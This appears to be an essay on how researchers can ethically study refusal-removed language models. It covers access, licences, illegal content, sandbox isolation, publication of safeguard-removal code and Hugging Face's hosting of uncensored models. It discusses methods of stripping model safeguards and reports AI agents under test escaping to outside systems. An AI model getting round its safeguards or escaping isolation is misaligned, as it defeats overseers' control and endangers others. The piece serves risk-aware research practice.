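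Removing refusals is an established method, but models keep getting more capable, so an analysis from an old paper may no longer hold. Under the 2026 rules, authors also can't justify a procedure just by showing that someone else used it before.

### Whether the study needs such a model

The easiest check is to give the original model the tasks and count its refusals. If it never refuses, as with gpt-oss on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, testing a copy with refusals removed would reveal little more about the model's ability.

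If the original model refuses a task, researchers may still be able to use a harmless one instead, as they did when they measured the jailbreak tax with school maths problems. Harmless tasks also work for finding off-target effects, but they are less useful for estimating dangerous ability.

When a study needs dangerous tasks, it should use no more of them than the question requires. For experiments on live services, USENIX tells researchers to look for less risky methods, even if they are harder, and to scale the experiments down. A paired comparison reaches the same precision with fewer dangerous answers than an unpaired one. But a study that is too small to detect the effect in question creates risk without producing knowledge, so researchers should calculate the sample size before they generate any answers.

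### Access to a developer's own version

Outside researchers may not need to make their own modified copy of a model if the developer gives them access to a helpful-only version. The developer keeps the weights and can monitor how the researchers use the model.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning highly capable models that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have qualified outside evaluators assess these models, and must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the versions with the fewest safety mitigations.

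The chapter's definitions support this reading. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), "model" generally includes the most advanced versions with limited or no safeguards. The list of risk sources includes "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", so a company that assessed only its public version would miss part of what the Code covers.

Under the Code, companies don't need outside evaluators if they fail to find any after a reasonable effort, or if the model is comparably safe to one they have already assessed. To qualify as comparably safe, a model must score no higher than the older one on a set of benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. It must also have no known difference in its abilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. Refusals could distort this comparison by lowering the new model's score. The Code tells companies to leave a wide safety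 margin for measurement errors, but testing versions without refusals would remove this source of error.

The Code doesn't give every researcher a right to these versions, so a student or a small laboratory still depends on a company's invitation. Its definition of independent evaluators requires them to have no financial dependence on the company and to reach their conclusions free from its control. The definition doesn't mention control over publication, which limited METR's review of gpt-oss. Researchers can make their own version of a published open-weight model, so a developer's version matters most before release and for closed models.

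### Permission to do the work

*The Menlo Report* tells researchers to identify the laws, contracts and private agreements that apply to their work, and to design the study around them. A model's licence is one of these agreements. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which lets people modify and redistribute the model, but Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.2 prohibits intentionally removing safety measures. A study that removes Llama 3.2's refusals could breach the policy even if it harms nobody.

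Researchers sometimes decide to break a model's terms of use. USENIX accepts this if they have weighed the risks and concluded that it was appropriate in their circumstances, and it lets them leave the details out of the paper. Other services used in the study have their own terms. For example, if a hosted model grades the answers, its provider may prohibit the material that the researchers send it.

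University ethics boards can miss these problems because their rules mainly protect research participants, and a comparison of two models has none. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues would ask instead whether the research could harm people. They warn that boards with little technical expertise may wrongly exempt a risky project from full review, and they expect researchers to point out the risks. USENIX doesn't accept a board's approval as a substitute for ethical analysis.

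The research team also needs protection, because reading violent or hateful answers for weeks can be distressing. USENIX expects teams to explain how they reduced that risk, and wants the most junior members to be free to make their own decisions about it.

### Material that is illegal to generate

Ethics approval does not make an illegal test legal. In the UK, making a sexual image of a child is a crime even if an AI model generated it and the purpose was to test the model. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let approved AI developers and child-protection organisations check whether models can produce such images. A researcher without that kind of authorisation should leave this category out of any tests and check existing collections of harmful prompts for it before running them.

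Other laws give researchers more protection. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, but academic research can count as a reasonable excuse. In the United States, the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law over good-faith security research. However, that policy covers access to computers and does not authorise generating illegal material. Researchers who work in several countries need legal advice for each one, because the legality of a test may vary between them.

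Sexual images of adults made without their consent raise a similar problem, but researchers can test for them more safely. In *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, Moon (2026) reports that researchers found that most models on the platform would generate such images. This presumably means most of the models they tested, since many models on Hugging Face don't produce images. Where the law allows it, researchers can run this test with pictures of consenting adults or with invented faces, but there is no comparable substitute for images of child abuse.

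### Isolating the model

In 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments. Researchers should therefore use isolation that holds even if the model tries to get out. An instruction to stay within the test works only if the model follows it, and a model modified to refuse less may also be less likely to stop at a boundary.

The safest arrangement is a network with no connection to the internet. Researchers install the software beforehand, use copies of the target systems and keep real passwords off every machine. If a task requires web browsing, they can supply saved pages. A person should try to break out of the test network before the model runs, and someone outside it should be able to shut it down. The original model needs the same isolation as the modified copy, for safety and because different environments would spoil the comparison.

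Repeated runs make small weaknesses matter. Suppose each run has a 0.1 percent chance of reaching an outside system, and the runs are independent. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

Cutting the chance per run to 0.01 percent lowers the total to about 10 percent, which is still high if an escape could damage a hospital or a power company.

*The Menlo Report* discusses an older version of this problem, in which a researcher runs live malicious software that accidentally infects other computers. It suggests weighing that risk against what computer users already experience, such as crashes and ordinary infections. This comparison is reasonable for software that is already circulating, but it works less well for a capable agent, which could choose a new target and attack it in a way nobody has seen before.

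The report recommends planning for unlikely accidents with severe consequences and having a list of people to notify, and this advice still applies. Telling everyone affected may be impossible, so the list should include service providers that can limit the damage. For an agent study, this would probably mean the cloud company, the university's security team and the model's developer.

### Handling dangerous answers

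A study that only collects text from a model needs less protection against escape, but the model's answers may still be dangerous. Researchers can limit how many people see them by running an automated grader on the same isolated computer and having qualified people check only a sample. Sending the answers to a hosted grader would give another company a copy.

Paired comparisons require a verdict for every item, but not the text of the answers once grading is complete. Researchers can publish these verdicts and keep the text encrypted. If someone disputes the grading, a reviewer can examine a sample of the answers under supervision.

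*The Menlo Report* recommends destroying risky data that identifies people once the research is over and others have had time to check the work. Researchers who keep such data must continue to protect it just as carefully. This rule applies directly to the logs of a real break-in, which may contain names and stolen passwords. Working instructions for an attack don't identify anyone, but keeping them creates a similar risk, so it makes sense to apply the same rule to them.

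### Choosing what to publish

Other researchers need enough information to check a result, but an attacker may be able to use some of it. *The Menlo Report* asks researchers to consider how malicious people could use a publication and whether the harm might outweigh the benefit.

| What researchers could publish | What another researcher gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and item-by-item verdicts | Can check the statistics | Very little, except a sign of which model is strongest |
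| Questions without answers | Can repeat the test on new models | Little, if the topics are already well known |
| Dangerous answers | Can check the grading | The information itself, if it is correct |
| Code that removes safeguards | Can repeat the modification | A way to modify other models |
| Modified weights | Can test the identical copy | A model that is ready to use |

OpenAI published its scores and methods for gpt-oss but withheld the weights of its worst-case copies, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests on them. The loss to science was real but moderate, because OpenAI could still show material to reviewers privately. The extra training turned out to offer attackers little in cybersecurity, but OpenAI couldn't have known that when it started, and it had no need to give the copies to everyone.

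With the Safety Gap Toolkit, Dombrowski and colleagues published their dangerous questions without answers but also released code that removes safeguards. The case for releasing the code is that modifying the model is part of the measurement. Outsiders can test a developer's claim that its new model resists tampering only by trying to remove the safeguards, and shared code lets them all make the same attempt. The code also helps smaller developers find out how fragile their models' refusals are before they publish anything.

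Attackers gained less from the code than it might seem, because other researchers had already described similar methods, and someone who only wanted a model that did not refuse could download an existing uncensored one.

The case against releasing the toolkit rests mostly on future models. Its developers could judge how dangerous Llama 3 was, but not every later model that someone might use the code on. Well-documented software from a research group may also work for people who would have failed with a hobbyist's version, and nobody can withdraw it once it is released. The argument that similar tools already exist has the same weakness as marginal-risk claims about model releases, since many small increases in risk can add up.

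Releasing the code probably added little risk in 2025. But the researchers could have kept most of the benefit by publishing only the measurement software, which can accept any pair of models, and giving the refusal-removal code to other researchers on request. People would then use modified models from different makers, which vary in quality, so their results would be harder to compare. That drawback outweighs the benefit of restricting the code when a method is already widely available, but restriction would be the better choice for a new method that works on models where older methods fail.

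USENIX encourages conference authors to release their code, data and models, but its 2027 rules let them withhold material that attackers could misuse. It asks them to share this material, if possible, with the reviewers, who must keep it confidential. The reviewers can then check the result before publication, although readers still have to trust the reviewers.

When a security study uncovers a flaw in real software, USENIX expects the researchers to immediately tell whoever is responsible for the software, unless they have a convincing reason to wait. If they publish first, attackers may exploit the flaw before anyone fixes it.

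### Hugging Face's content policy

Researchers who share modified weights would probably use Hugging Face, which has its own rules. Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Transformer, November 11, 2026) that the platform had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. In July, the platform hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

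Hugging Face's policy prohibits developing or distributing models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the report. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose description said it was for offensive cyber operations. The same developer's other "unrestricted" models stayed online, including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Another uploader claimed that a modified GLM-5.3 had successfully written several kinds of malicious software in tests.

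Not all of the 6,500 models violate this policy. If someone removes a model's refusals in order to write fiction or study extremism, the resulting model isn't designed for cyberattacks, even if it could help with one. The model advertised for its ability to write malicious software is much harder to reconcile with the policy.

A policy based on a model's stated purpose is also easy to evade, because an uploader can replace "for offensive operations" with "for research" without changing the weights. Hugging Face could test what models do instead of relying on their descriptions, but testing thousands of models and their compressed copies would be expensive. It could start with modified versions of the most capable models, such as GLM-5.3. 何 reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful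 request once its safeguards were removed.

### The dispute over open release

In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter in support of open weights. Supporters of open models argue that developers are more accountable when outsiders can examine their models. Matched pairs are one example of such examination, since outside researchers need the weights to build them. Hugging Face also depended on an open model to investigate the break-in it suffered.

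Critics stress that a developer can't take a release back. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Transformer that the benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh the risks. George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, made a broader complaint about open-weight models. Stokel-Walker quotes him as saying that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, so it benefits when people worry about them, though Kurtz may still be right.

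Some security staff need models that don't refuse because they have to reproduce what an attacker would do. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals claims that most demand for such models comes from legitimate research, but gives no data for this. The security expert Alan Woodward sees clear risks in distributing the models freely, but considers them effective for investigating software flaws.

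Companies have started to sell access to models that do not refuse. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes one such service, which offers modified versions of models such as GLM-5.3 through a browser. The service's co-founder says it helps defenders "move as fast as possible". Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares such models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them to cause harm. Some security companies value the service for advanced red-teaming, while others prefer to train existing models further.

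A hosted service could in principle offer defenders a model without refusals while still checking their identities and monitoring for abuse. This service lets customers set their own limits but has not yet introduced robust identity checks, so it lacks much of the safety advantage that a hosted model has over a downloaded one.

Defenders' needs are a good argument for private copies and vetted access, but a weak one for publishing modified weights, because a competent security team can modify an open model itself. Many attackers can do this too. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told WXXI News that the work once took a senior data scientist but that anyone with a cheap laptop can now do it. Taking down modified copies would therefore slow the least skilled attackers but do little about the rest. The developer's decision to publish the original weights matters far more, and for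 a highly capable model, that decision should be based on tests of a version without safeguards.

The AI researcher Andy Arditi has called for a compromise between models that their developers fully control and models with almost no limits. He reportedly wants researchers to study ways of customising a model without removing all its safeguards. A malware analyst, for example, could use a model that explains malicious code but still refuses to help with biological weapons. This would suit many defenders, but it wouldn't stop someone with the weights from removing the remaining refusals.

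### Keeping or deleting the weights

When a study ends, the researchers still have the modified model. If they made an ordinary refusal-removed copy themselves, they lose little by deleting it, because they can record which original they used and make another. A copy downloaded from a hobbyist may be irreplaceable, because the hobbyist could remove it from the platform at any time. In that case, researchers can keep an encrypted copy for a fixed period so that others can check their results.

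Deciding whether to keep a worst-case fine-tuned model is harder. Making it may have required expensive training and specialist data, so a thief would gain more from it than from an ordinary copy. It is also more useful to keep, because evaluators could run it on new tests years later as a fixed baseline.

Anyone who keeps a modified model needs security that matches the risk it poses. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* defines one kind of outside threat as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. Few university laboratories could withstand such an attack. They could instead give the weights to the original developer or a government institute, if either will take them, or delete them. Deletion has to include backups, cloud storage and every computer that ran the model, and one named person should confirm it.
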